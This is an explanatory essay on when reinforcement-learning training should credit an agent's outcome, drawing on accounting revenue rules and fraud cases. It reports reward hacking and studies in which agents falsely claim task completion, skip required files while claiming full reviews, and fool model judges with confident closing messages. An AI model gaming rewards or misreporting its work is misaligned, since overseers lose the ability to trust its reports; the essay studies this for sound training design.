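# When to credit an agent's outcome as achieved during training

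## What it means to credit an outcome too early

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent attempts a task and receives a score, and the training procedure then adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers use this method to train AI systems that write software, browse the web and answer customers' questions. The score in these tasks depends on a judgement that the task is done, and that judgement often comes before the result is final. For example, a customer-service agent may be rewarded when a ticket closes, and the customer may write back the next morning with the same problem.

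Premature credit is reward given before an outcome is final, safe from reversal, or observable. Its opposite is reward for the settled outcome, which is the result once nobody expects later events to change it. Accountants have faced a similar choice for much longer, because they must decide when a sale counts as earned.

### How reward changes a model

Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the process as a loop. The agent observes part of its environment and takes an action. The action changes the state, which is the situation the environment is now in, and a reward may follow. The rule by which the agent picks actions is its policy, and training looks for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. One run from start to finish is an episode. The rewards from step t to the end of the episode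 add up to the return:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value. At γ = 1, delay does not reduce a reward's value.

Lambert's *Lecture 3*, from a course on training language models, applies these terms to a chatbot. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the policy is the set of probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. An episode is one prompt and one completed answer, and γ is typically 1. For agents that use tools, Zhang's *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) treats each turn, rather than each token, as an action. It puts a typical episode at 10 to more than 100 turns, usually with a single reward at the end. In one software-repair setup that Zhang cites, agents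 averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt.

The reward comes from a verifier, which may be a test suite, another model or a person. It then changes the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the core of the update as

Δθ ∝ Ψₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here θ stands for the weights and π for the policy. Moving the weights in the direction of the gradient term on the right makes action aₜ more likely in state sₜ. Ψₜ measures how good the outcome was. The action becomes more likely if Ψₜ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

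Many methods measure Ψ against a baseline. In one that Lambert describes, the model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the average reward of the others. Every token in the attempt gets that score. Suppose the model makes four attempts at one support ticket. One fixes the problem and closes the ticket, one closes it without a fix, and two leave it open. If closing the ticket earns a reward of 1, both attempts that close it score 1 − ⅓ = +⅔ and the other two score −⅔, so the false fix gets as much reinforcement as the real one. If only the real fix earns 1, it scores +1 and the other three score −⅓ each. The formula can't correct a mistaken reward, because it contains no other information about the outcome.

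Lambert's lecture calls a checkable reward such as mathematical correctness "ground truth". It adds that developers often reduce or drop the penalty that keeps a model near its starting point, since the model has less to exploit in such a reward. That reasoning works for a sum, because the correctness of the answer is fixed once the model writes it. It applies poorly to a closed ticket or an accepted code change, because a check can be accurate about the current state but wrong about the eventual result.

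### Two questions that share the word "credit"

Researchers already use "credit" for a different problem, temporal credit assignment, which is working out which past decisions deserve the reward for an outcome. Pignatelli and colleagues trace the problem to Marvin Minsky, who observed in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) phrases the question as "given an outcome, how relevant were past decisions?" The literature is large, and Zhang's survey alone covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026.

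Working out which step earned a reward does not settle whether the reward was due yet. Zhang defines the credit of a step as the expected difference in final reward between the action the agent took and some reference action, starting from the same restored state. Because credit is calculated from the final reward, if that reward records only whether the ticket closed, even a perfect method will credit the turn that got the ticket closed when the customer's problem remains. Zhang notes that a different time horizon or verifier defines a different quantity, so someone must decide beforehand when the reward is due.

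Reducing one of these two problems also makes the other worse. A designer who waits for the outcome to settle gets a more accurate reward, but more has happened in the meantime, so the reward is harder to trace to its cause. Pignatelli and colleagues list delay among the conditions that make it hard to tell whether an outcome came from luck or good choices.

### Unfinished, reversible and unseen

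The simplest form of premature credit is reward for unfinished work. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which an annotator model found the first error in each failed attempt and the agent earned credit for the turns before it. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the task score fell 42 points below that of GiGPO, the training method the experiment built on, because the agent earned credit for correct browsing without making a purchase. On a search-and-answer task, success fell to zero, and 96% of attempts never gave an answer. The same reward gained 3.2 points on a set of household tasks whose steps form a chain, so rewarding unfinished work is not always harmful. The effect depends on whether the early steps by themselves lead toward completing the task.

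An agent can also learn to stop too soon when the verifier rewards only correct work. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an image model that could either revise its picture or declare it done. At first, a wrong declaration was penalized 0.5 and a right one received no bonus, so stopping broke even only at complete certainty. Adding a bonus for correct declarations and a penalty for editing an image that was already right moved the break-even point to 50% confidence, and accuracy fell from 82 to 79. The drop is small and comes from a single pair of runs, but 112 of the model's 116 final failures were wrong images it had declared done.

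Other work is finished but can still be reversed. Software projects "merge" a code change when they accept it, which seems like a natural time to credit a coding agent. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed merged code in 182 open-source projects over 13 months. Later changes replaced or removed agents' lines at about the same overall rate as human-written lines, but the rate of corrective changes (bug fixes, security fixes and outright reverts) was 46% higher for the agents' code.

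That last figure is in dispute. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, applied the same study design to their own data from 215 projects and found that the result for corrective changes depends on how one classifies the purpose of each later change. Keyword rules, which Xia and Miller used with a language model for unclear cases, agreed with human labels far less well than language models did (0.38 against roughly 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement). Xia and Miller had reported 0.94 for their combined classifier, checked against one author's labels on 100 changes. It is therefore unsettled whether agents do worse than people. Merged code from both goes on to need corrections, which matters more for the timing of reward than the comparison does. Many later edits, however, extend a feature rather than reverse earlier work.

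The hardest outcomes to credit at the right time are those that nobody will undo but whose quality is not yet visible. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed working functions from real projects and had agents rewrite them. They kept only rewrites that passed the tests for the original behaviour, so a reward based on those tests would have been the same for the agent's version and the human original. They then gave an agent a follow-on task, once on top of each version. Agents mostly did worse when building on agent code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. But in four of the 16 pairings of model and benchmark they did as well or better on agent code, and each pairing had only one run per task. Standard measures of code complexity generally failed to explain the gap, while small differences in input validation and error handling predicted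 it better.

These cases need different fixes. Moving the reward to a later event, such as the purchase, prevents credit for unfinished work. Waiting before giving the reward catches reversals, but it does much less to reveal quality. The quality of the code in Patel and colleagues' experiment, for example, could have stayed hidden for a year if nobody had tried to build on it.

### A hundred support tickets

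Suppose two policies each handle 100 support tickets. Policy A closes 70, and customers later reopen 5 of them. Policy B closes 95, and customers reopen 40. Assume a reopened ticket counts as unsolved.

| | Closed | Reopened | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 70 | 5 | 65 |
| Policy B | 95 | 40 | 55 |

With one point per closed ticket, B wins by 95 to 70. With one point per settled ticket, A wins by 65 to 55.

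Training adjusts one model gradually rather than choosing between two finished policies, but the effect is the same. Suppose a model handles a fraction p of its tickets as B would and the rest as A would. Its reward per 100 tickets is 70 + 25p if reward is given when a ticket is closed, and 65 − 10p if it is given for the settled outcome. The first expression grows with p, so each round of updates tends to make B's approach more common until little else is left. Updates based on the second would push the model toward A's approach. The shift toward B's approach can happen without anyone wanting reopened tickets. That approach might just be a habit of sending a plausible answer and closing the ticket, which the model stumbled on in some early attempts and which happened to earn reward.

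The harm comes from the difference in reopening rates, about 7% of closed tickets for A and 42% for B. If customers reopened the same share whatever the agent did, crediting tickets at closing would inflate both scores without changing their order. Premature credit distorts training when the agent's choices affect how much of its work is later undone. Partial correction may not be enough. Deducting half a point for each reopened ticket still leaves B ahead, 75 to 67.5.

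The example is a case of reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting flaws in how it is measured instead of doing the task. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a pair of reward functions hackable if they rank two policies in opposite orders, as rewards for closed and settled tickets do here. They also prove that if all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. They acknowledge that their definition is conservative. The result shows that two policies ranked in opposite orders exist, but a given training run may never reach them.

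Commercial support agents already work under rules of this kind. The software company Intercom charges clients $0.99 for each resolution by its agent, Fin (Sher, *Fin AI Agent outcomes*). A resolution counts when the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom deducts the charge, even in a later billing period. This is much closer to the settled column than to the closed one. The rule still counts a customer who gives up and leaves quietly as resolved, and presumably one who starts a new conversation instead. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's community forum, one client reported that 16 of 40 tickets were marked as resolved but that Fin had not solved 9 of those 16. That would cut the resolution rate from 40% to 17.5% (the post says 12.5%, apparently a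 slip), though the sample is small and comes from a single client.

The same events can be used for both billing and training. VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that Intercom had trained a new model for Fin with reinforcement learning "grounded in real resolution outcomes", but did not give the definition of a resolution used for the reward. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* reports that Fin resolves almost two million issues a week. If 1% of those were wrongly counted as resolved, the error would affect nearly 20,000 conversations a week.

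### How accountants time a sale

A business that uses cash accounting records a sale when the money arrives. Under accrual accounting, which large companies use, it records the sale when it has earned the money, whether or not the customer has paid. If a software firm signs a three-year service contract in December and collects all $36,000 at once, it records $36,000 that month under cash accounting, but $1,000 a month for 36 months under accrual accounting, as it delivers the service.

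A company's revenue is the amount it records as earned from its customers, and its profit is what remains after costs. Revenue recognition is the decision on when to record a sale as earned, which current standards tie to the point at which the customer gains control of the goods or service. Accrual accounting gives a fairer picture of a year's business than the bank balance does, but it requires judgement, mostly by managers. Public companies must therefore hire an auditor, an outside accountant who examines the accounts and gives an opinion on whether they present the company's position fairly. If published accounts turn out to be materially wrong, the company has to correct and reissue them, which is called a restatement.

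The contract brings in $36,000 either way, but timing matters because other people act on the figures for each period. Suppose a sales director earns a bonus if the year's revenue reaches $10 million. On 31 December the total stands at $9.8 million, and a $300,000 order is due to ship on 5 January. Recording it five days early secures the bonus. Senior managers can also gain from recording sales early, because they often hold much of their wealth in the company's shares, and the share price can fall sharply when a quarter's profit narrowly misses forecasts. Recording the order early also takes $300,000 from next year's revenue, so the temptation to do it again is somewhat stronger the following December.

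Reinforcement learning is analogous because it also bases reward on a measure that can rise before the result is achieved, and so favours whatever raises the measure sooner. The two cases differ in intent, because the director knows which year the order belongs to and may hold back for fear of the auditor or the courts, while policy B can win without knowing the rule. They also differ in how errors can be repaired. An accountant can reverse a false entry without changing the rest of the ledger, but a false reward has already changed the model's weights, and the altered model produces the later attempts in training.

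## Choosing the event that counts as achievement

The order that ships on 5 January could count as a sale when the customer signs, when the goods leave the warehouse, when they arrive, when the customer approves them or when the money comes in. A code change or a support ticket passes through a similar series of events. Whoever trains the agent has to pick one as the credit event, the observable event that triggers the reward.

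### One test for every sale

Companies in many countries outside the United States decide when to record revenue from a sale using *International Financial Reporting Standard 15 Revenue from Contracts with Customers* (IFRS 15), which the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) issued in 2014. American companies follow ASC 606, which is nearly identical because the IASB and its US counterpart developed the two standards together.

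The rule has five steps. A company identifies the contract, identifies the separate promises in it, works out the total price, divides that price among the promises, and records each share as revenue when it keeps that promise. Suppose a manufacturer sells a machine with a year's maintenance for $10,800, and would charge $10,000 for the machine alone and $2,000 for the maintenance alone. It splits the price in the same proportion, so it records $9,000 when the customer gets the machine and $150 a month for the maintenance.

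Applying IFRS 15 to reinforcement learning is an analogy, and it fails in places. The standard's first four steps carry over easily. Before the first attempt, a designer decides what the task is, how many separate results it asks for and how much reward each one carries. The IASB treats a promise as separate only if the customer could benefit from that item without the rest of the contract, and if the item is more than an input to something larger. By that test, a request to fix a bug and translate the manual contains two results. A bug fix and the configuration change it depends on are one result, so neither earns a reward alone.

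The fifth step depends on control, which the IASB defines as the ability to decide how to use an asset and to receive almost all of its remaining benefit. A company has earned the money when the customer has that ability. The IASB's *IFRS 15 Revenue from Contracts with Customers* explains that the two boards also considered letting companies record revenue as they carry out productive work, but chose transfer to the customer instead. The rejected model would be like rewarding an agent for editing files or sending messages, and an agent can do plenty of both without helping anyone.

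A seller can keep control of goods even after they have left. If the seller has a right or a duty to buy them back, the customer does not control them. Goods that a dealer holds on consignment belong to the manufacturer until some later event, such as the dealer's own sale. A seller earns nothing from a software licence until the customer has the code that unlocks the program. Merging a new feature into a software project but leaving it switched off is a close parallel.

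### Five signs that control has passed

Some sales transfer control gradually, and companies record those over time. For the rest, the IASB lists five indicators that control has passed. The table applies each indicator to two agent tasks, fixing a reported bug in a project's code and handling a shopper's refund request for an online shop. Each entry describes a situation that favours giving credit.

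| Indicator | Question | Code change | Refund request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller has a right to payment now | What work remains? | None: the fix covers every case in the bug report | None: no employee has to finish the request |
| The customer has legal title | Who can still change or cancel the result? | Only the maintainers, because the agent's access has ended | Nobody at the shop can cancel the transfer |
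| The customer has possession | Who holds the result? | Users have the fix in a released version | The shopper has the money |
| The customer has the risks and rewards of ownership | Who bears a failure? | The maintainers, who would repair any new bug | The shop, which would lose the money if the refund was a mistake |
| The customer has accepted the item | Who has accepted it? | A maintainer who reviewed the change | The shop, under its policy, and the shopper |

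The IASB does not use the five indicators as a checklist, and each can be misleading. A seller may keep legal title only to protect against non-payment. A customer may hold goods that the seller controls, or a seller may hold goods that the customer controls. In the refund task, the shopper might reply with thanks after the agent says the money is on its way. That looks like acceptance, but a designer who chose the reply as the credit event would be rewarding the agent for its message while the money was still in the shop's account.

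The refund task also involves two parties, the shop, which wants its policy followed, and the shopper, who wants the money. An agent could get many grateful replies by approving every request at the shop's expense, or avoid every improper refund by refusing every request. The credit event therefore has to cover both interests, for example by requiring that the agent make the right decision under the policy and, if that decision is to pay, that the shopper receive the money.

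The analogy does not hold for risk. A buyer who takes over the risk that a machine will fail has good reason to inspect it first, so the transfer of risk is some evidence of quality. An agent has no risk to transfer, because the maintainers or the shop bear it from the moment the agent acts. Using this indicator would therefore mean crediting the agent immediately, however poor the work. Risk is more useful for deciding whose verdict to wait for, since the people who would have to repair a failure have the strongest reason to look for one.

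### Set-up work earns nothing

Under paragraph 25 of IFRS 15, a company's preparatory work earns no revenue unless it transfers something to the customer. In January 2019 the committee that interprets the IASB's standards considered a stock exchange that charged one fee for a company's initial listing and another for staying listed. Before the listing, the exchange carried out due diligence, reviewed the application, issued a ticker symbol and published the security on its order book. The committee concluded that this necessary work was not a separate service. The customer had bought only one service, being listed, which was the same on the first day as on every later day.

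In 2026, the accounting firm Deloitte reached the same result for AI agents in *Accounting for Outcome-Based Pricing in an Agentic AI Software Product*. In one example, a customer pays a vendor $250,000 up front for "agent training and readiness". The vendor tunes its agent on its own systems, using the customer's old support tickets, and the customer can use nothing until the agent goes live. Deloitte therefore treats the tuning as set-up. The answer may change if the vendor works on the customer's systems, because the customer may then control the improvements as the vendor makes them.

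For a coding agent, set-up includes reading the repository, installing software and reproducing the bug. For a refund agent, it includes finding the order and checking who the shopper is. Deloitte's exception also applies here. If the coding agent adds a test to the project that reproduces the bug, the maintainers can use the test even if the fix never arrives. The test could reasonably earn its own credit if the maintainers asked for one.

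The shopping agent that earned credit for correct browsing and then bought nothing is a good reason to follow the paragraph 25 rule. But applying the rule strictly can hinder training. Unlike accounts, which only have to describe a business, rewards are used to train the agent, and an agent that almost never completes its task learns very little if it is rewarded only at completion.

### Acceptance, silence and finished work that waits

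Many contracts let a customer reject goods that do not meet the specification. Under the IASB guidance, the customer's acceptance is a formality if the seller can determine objectively that the goods meet the specification. For example, if the contract specifies size and weight, the seller can measure both. If the seller can't tell, it has to wait for the customer to accept the goods.

A request to make a function return the right answers for a list of inputs fits the objective case, and a reviewer's approval adds little once the tests pass. A request to make code easier to maintain is different, because code can pass its tests and still be hard to work with. In Patel and colleagues' experiment, the rewritten functions passed all the original tests, yet agents mostly did worse when building on them. Passing tests can replace a reviewer's judgment only for the properties the tests measure.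 Similarly, a program can check a refund's amount, deadline and account, but somebody has to judge whether an unusual request deserved an exception.

Under a separate rule for goods on trial, if the customer owes nothing until the trial ends, control passes when the customer accepts the goods or the trial lapses, so silence eventually counts as acceptance. Intercom's billing rule similarly counts a customer who leaves without asking for more as resolved. But silence is stronger evidence for giving credit when the user loses something by staying silent. A customer who lets a trial lapse has to pay, which is a good reason to speak up, while a shopper who abandons a support chat has no such reason to report the failure.

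Sometimes a result is finished but has not moved. In a bill-and-hold sale, the seller invoices the customer and keeps the goods until the customer wants them, perhaps because the customer has no space. The IASB allows the seller to record revenue at that stage only if the customer has control under the usual test and four further conditions hold:

- The arrangement has a genuine reason, such as a request from the customer.
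- The seller has identified the goods separately as the customer's.
- The goods are ready to go.
- The seller cannot use them or send them to anyone else.

A coding agent can face this situation when a project stops merging changes shortly before a release. Its fix could reasonably earn credit while it waits if the maintainers imposed the delay, the fix exists as a separate change, it would merge today without conflict, and the agent can no longer alter it. A refund that waits for the shop's Friday payment run might qualify under similar conditions. If the agent chose to report the fix now and submit it later, the first condition fails, and the last probably does too. The IASB also has sellers set aside part of the price for any storage they still owe. For code, the equivalent duty would be to keep the fix compatible with other people's changes.

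### Agents sold by the successful outcome

Some vendors of AI agents now charge only when the agent succeeds, so their contracts have to define success. Deloitte bases the accounting on what the vendor has promised, which can be either access to an agent that stands ready for whatever requests come in or a set number of successful outcomes. A vendor that promises access generally records a fixed fee evenly over the contract, while one that promises a set number of outcomes records revenue as each outcome occurs.

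In one example, a customer prepays $5 million for 250,000 resolved refund cases, or $20 each. A case counts only if it meets the contract's quality criteria and the agent completes it without passing it to a person. To complete a case, the agent must check eligibility, apply the policy, trigger the refund or credit and send confirmation. Failed attempts do not reduce the customer's balance. The vendor holds the $5 million on the first day but has earned none of it, and after 100,000 resolved cases it has earned $2 million.

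Other contracts combine the two. A fraud-monitoring vendor charges $1 million a year for access, plus $3 each time its agent blocks a fraudulent attempt on its own and an agreed method validates the block. Deloitte classes the promise as access, but the vendor still records each $3 when the success occurs, because the fee belongs to a specific success in a specific period. Similarly, if a refund agent's fee depends on its success rate each month, the vendor records the fee once it knows the month's rate. But if the fee depends on a single rate for the whole year, no part of it belongs to any one month, so the vendor has to estimate the total and spread it over the year.

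An access fee has no useful counterpart in training, because it is the same whatever the agent does. The method that compares each attempt with the average of the others cancels out any reward that every attempt receives equally.

Outcome fees translate better, particularly in Deloitte's invoice-processing example. The vendor earns $1.25 for each invoice that its agents process without human help and post correctly, provided that the approvals follow the customer's rules and nobody reverses the transaction for cause within an agreed window. Posting is the easiest event to observe, but the fee also depends on the transaction not being reversed during that window. One agent captures the invoice, another matches it to the order and a third posts it, and all three share one definition of success. In a different example, four agents are each useful alone, so each has its own definition of success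 and its own price, from $2.25 to $12.

Not every contract term would make a good reward. In the contract with the monthly success rate, the vendor receives $12,000 at 60% and nothing below that. If 1,000 requests are eligible, the 600th success earns the full $12,000 and the 601st adds nothing. This jump rewards small manipulations near the threshold, including disputes about which requests were eligible. The definition of success also excludes any case that the agent passes to a person, so training on it would discourage handovers even when a person is needed. The contract partly addresses this by leaving fraud investigations and requests with missing data out of the calculation. A training designer would need similar exclusions, or a reward for correct handovers.

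Several of the examples also assume that the customer gains nothing from a failed attempt. That is more plausible for refunds than for code, where a partial fix may save a maintainer hours of work.

### Sunbeam's orders

The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces accounting rules for public companies, found that Sunbeam, a maker of household appliances and outdoor products, recorded sales of goods it was still holding (*In the Matter of Sunbeam Corporation*, 2001). From the second quarter of 1997, Sunbeam offered customers discounts and other incentives to order goods before they needed them. Many had no room for out-of-season stock, so Sunbeam held it for them. It typically paid for storage, insurance and shipping, and often let customers return what they could not sell.

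The conditions for bill-and-hold sales at the time came from an earlier SEC case and resembled today's. The buyer had to request the arrangement, have a substantial business purpose for it and bear the risks of ownership. Sunbeam's sales met none of these three conditions, and the SEC called them "little more than projected orders disguised as sales". The sales added $29 million to revenue in the last quarter of 1997 and $35 million in the first quarter of 1998. In a related deal, Sunbeam recorded $1.5 million for barbecue grills that a wholesaler could return at Sunbeam's expense, and the wholesaler returned all of them.

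By early 1998 some customers held as much as 80 weeks' stock of particular products. Russell Kersh, the chief financial officer, ordered all return authorizations deleted from the computer system, which delayed some returns long enough to keep them out of that quarter's figures. Sunbeam later restated its 1997 income from $189 million to $93 million. Bill-and-hold sales, which added $4.5 million to fourth-quarter income, account for only part of the difference. Managers had also created at least $35 million of improper reserves in 1996 and used them to raise 1997 income.

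Kersh and the chief executive, Albert Dunlap, settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC reported that they accepted permanent bans from serving as officers or directors of public companies, and penalties of $200,000 for Kersh and $500,000 for Dunlap. Neither had sold Sunbeam shares or received a performance bonus during the period.

Sunbeam treated the signed order as its credit event, and it could pay buyers to sign. An agent could do much the same if its credit event were the user's confirmation. A support agent that can issue vouchers might learn to offer one just before asking whether the problem is solved. The condition that the buyer must request the arrangement suggests the remedy of giving more weight to confirmations that users volunteer than to those the agent solicits.

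Each sale Sunbeam brought forward left a gap in a later quarter, and the gaps eventually became too large to hide. An agent in training usually starts every episode afresh, so its later rewards may never reveal a similar problem.

### L3's invoices

L3, a defence contractor, is a harder case because the company had done the work. It maintained aircraft for the US Army at a fixed price, and in 2013 its staff identified $50.6 million of unbilled work. Company lawyers estimated that the Army would pay about $30 million of it. Negotiations were still open in late December when David Pruitt, the division's vice president of finance, told a subordinate to create invoices in L3's internal system but keep them out of the Army's billing system.

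In the SEC's *In the Matter of David Pruitt, CPA* (2017), enforcement staff alleged that an L3 division recorded revenue as soon as a clerk generated an invoice, whether or not anyone sent it. By their count, 69 invoices added $17.9 million and lifted the division past 75% of its profit plan, the threshold for management bonuses. Pruitt received a bonus of $62,100 and the division's president received $183,500, according to the trade publication CFO. L3 later rescinded both. About six months after the invoices first raised concern, investigators found paper copies on a shelf in a billing supervisor's office.

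In Accounting Today's *SEC charges former L3 executives with accounting missteps*, Pruitt's lawyer said it was undisputed that L3 had fully performed the work, that the amounts were immaterial and that the company had "fully collected on the receivables at issue". The sum was about 0.14% of L3's $12.6 billion in sales that year.

The case ended in November 2019 with a settlement, the SEC's *In the Matter of David Pruitt, CPA* (2019). Pruitt agreed to pay $25,000 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC now put the premature revenue at $15.45 million. It found that Pruitt had broken the rule against falsifying a company's books, but its findings no longer included the bonuses or the charge of knowingly circumventing L3's controls. The SEC also found that L3 had recovered $30 million from the Army for cost overruns on the contract, including payment for items on the invoices. This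 gives the defence some support, but it does not establish that the Army paid those invoices in full.

L3 was wrong to record the money early, even if it came in the end, because managers and investors relied on the 2013 figures before anyone knew what the Army would pay. The eventual result is a better defence of early credit for a single training attempt. Training has no financial year, so if an agent is rewarded at an early event and the result then arrives, the attempt earns the same reward as it would have if credit had waited for the result.

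It is a weaker defence of the rule that gave the credit. An unsent invoice takes almost no effort to create, and the same procedure could have recorded all $50.6 million, of which the lawyers expected to collect about 59%. Similarly, if maintainers eventually merge 95 of every 100 fixes that a coding agent submits before training, crediting submission would be nearly as accurate as crediting merging at first. But training on that reward could lower the merge rate, because a careless fix would earn as much as a careful one.

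Crediting an outcome early does little harm when the agent's choices no longer affect what follows. A refund that only has to clear overnight may qualify for early credit if the agent could not have entered the wrong account, but a fix that nobody has reviewed does not qualify.

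## Checking a completion claim against the facts

An agent's claim that it has completed a task is the same kind of evidence as L3's unsent invoices, because in both cases the party that stands to gain produces the evidence alone. The comparison does not apply to intent.

A designer can check an agent's claim of completion in three ways. Another model can judge the transcript, which is the record of the agent's messages and actions. Tests can run the agent's product on chosen inputs. A program or a person can inspect the state the agent left behind, such as a shop's payment records.

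| Evidence | What it costs | Errors it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's claim | Nothing | Any failure the agent does not notice or does not report |
| A model's judgement of the transcript | At least one model call per attempt | Failures that come with a convincing account |
| Tests | Work to write them, then computing time | Faults outside what the tests cover, and passes by shortcut |
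| Inspection of the resulting state | Access to the records and an exact description of the right result | Right results reached by a forbidden route, and qualities nobody described |

### What agents claim when they fail

AppWorld is a benchmark of tasks in simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps. An agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, and the benchmark then checks whether the state of the apps matches what the task required. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,879 failed runs in which the agent had written one of the two words. The agent had written "success" in 1,425 of them (75.8%).

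That figure is a share of failed runs, not of all runs, and comes from older models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. It covers only two of the four agent designs in the data. The other two wrote "success" whenever they finished, so their claims carried no information. The rate was highest on the easiest tasks (88%, compared with 70% on the hardest).

Advani also examined newer models on tau2-bench, where they act as customer-service agents for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. False success made up just under half of the failures at the airline and the shop, but only 3% at the telecoms company, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. The customer's check may explain the difference, but Advani leaves this as a hypothesis because only one setting had such a check, and that setting produced just 15 false successes.

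The share of claims that are false is more useful to a designer who might reward claims. Tau2-bench had 616 false successes and 8,146 real ones, so if agents claimed every real success, about 7% of their claims were false. That looks tolerable at the start of training, but the share would probably rise if claims were rewarded, because an agent would get the same reward whether or not it did the work.

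Some of these agents may have been unable to do what the customer asked. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work that was long but feasible. It gave 12 models five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, whose files fit in each model's working memory. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output. Even so, the agent left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The combined rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. These rates do not carry over to agent work in general, because the researchers built the tasks to demand thoroughness, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce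 the behaviour.

The researchers also planted defects in each task. In runs where the agent falsely claimed a complete review, it missed 58% of them, against 32% in runs where it opened every file. It missed the most, 77%, in runs where it admitted its review was incomplete. Rewarding honest reporting alone would therefore have favoured the least useful reviews, but a reward based only on defects found would not have depended on whether the report was true.

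Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards the appearance of completion, though they did not test this. They cite OpenAI's explanation that its o3 model made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for reporting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Perhaps the training did not carry over to tedious tasks, which create different incentives from impossible ones.

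Instructions do reduce false completion claims, but far too many remain to reward such claims without checking them. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) ran small open models on tasks they had deliberately obstructed, for instance by making a required file unavailable. Qwen3-8B falsely reported completion in 80.9% of runs when the prompt urged it not to give up, 73.6% with a neutral prompt, and 33.1% when the prompt asked it to report its limitations. Gemma3-12B did so in 57.9% of runs under each of the first two prompts and 37.7% under the third.

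### Reaching the goal and knowing it

An agent can also finish a task without noticing. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 episodes in simulated houses. The agent saw only a first-person camera view, with no signal that an action had worked. One score measured whether the agent reached the goal, and a second measured whether it reached the goal and then ended the episode with a correct report.

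Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B each reached the goal in about 40% of episodes, but on the second score they got 37.1% and 17.4%. InternVL reached the goal in 399 episodes, and in 201 of them it carried on until it ran out of steps, mostly moving around the house. Other models made the opposite error and reported success without reaching the goal. Across the ten models analysed most closely, between 65% and 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no progress.

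Giving agents more information about individual actions fixed this for only some models. When agents received simulator feedback that an object was out of reach or a path was blocked, Gemini-3.1-Pro gained 13 points on the second score and InternVL gained 1.5.

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 25 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. A verifier scored the physical result without showing the agent its verdict. GPT-6 Astra failed 20 of 75 attempts and claimed success in 3 of those failures. Claude Opus 5 claimed success in 13 of 38 failures with one set of supporting software and in 11 of 41 with another. False claims made up about 5% of Astra's success claims and 27% of Opus 5's in both set-ups. The gap between the models is encouraging, but the benchmark has only 25 tasks, each in one fixed scene, and neither agent was rewarded for its claims.

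Both studies suggest keeping the reward for the state of the world separate from the reward for the agent's report. If only the state of the world counts, an InternVL agent that wanders off after switching on the lamp still earns full credit, so it never learns to stop. Rewarding only the report lets an agent earn full credit without leaving its starting position.

### Why model judges miss false success

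A common way to check a claim is to show the transcript to a second model and ask whether the agent did the job. Advani tested how well five such judges could tell false successes from real ones on tau2-bench. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had an AUROC of 0.64, which means it rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one about 64% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%.

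Sonnet reached 0.64 only when Advani removed the agent's closing message, and scored 0.58 with the message left in. Adding the benchmark's full description of the correct result did not raise the best score. The judges seem to have had enough information but given too much weight to the agent's confident closing message.

Advani's second comparison supports this. The judges scored false successes against honest failures, in which the agent admitted that it could not finish. Both kinds had failed, so a sound judge would rate them equally suspicious and score about 0.5. The judges scored between 0.18 and 0.30, so they regularly rated an agent that falsely claimed success as less suspicious than one that admitted failure. Using such a judge as a reward would train agents to stop admitting failure.

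On AppWorld, the agents wrote no closing messages, and the judges saw only the sequence of calls to the apps. The best AUROC was 0.54. Advani attributes this to judges treating long, complicated sequences as a sign of completion, even when the agent had only read data. Telling the judges that reading alone cannot complete such a task helped GPT-4o but made Sonnet worse. However, the sample contained only false successes and honest failures, so a judge that correctly rejected every run would also have scored about 0.5. The AppWorld result is therefore much weaker evidence against judges than the tau2-bench results.

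Advani proposes a faster alternative to a judge, a simple statistical classifier based on which words or calls occur in a run. It takes about a millisecond, compared with four seconds for a judge, and scored 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks it had not seen. The paper also reports that when each method flagged the most suspicious tenth of runs, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the judge caught 13%. These percentages are not comparable, because the reported precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's sample and nearly half of the judge's. Even a perfect judge could have caught only about a fifth of the false successes in its sample by flagging a tenth of the runs.

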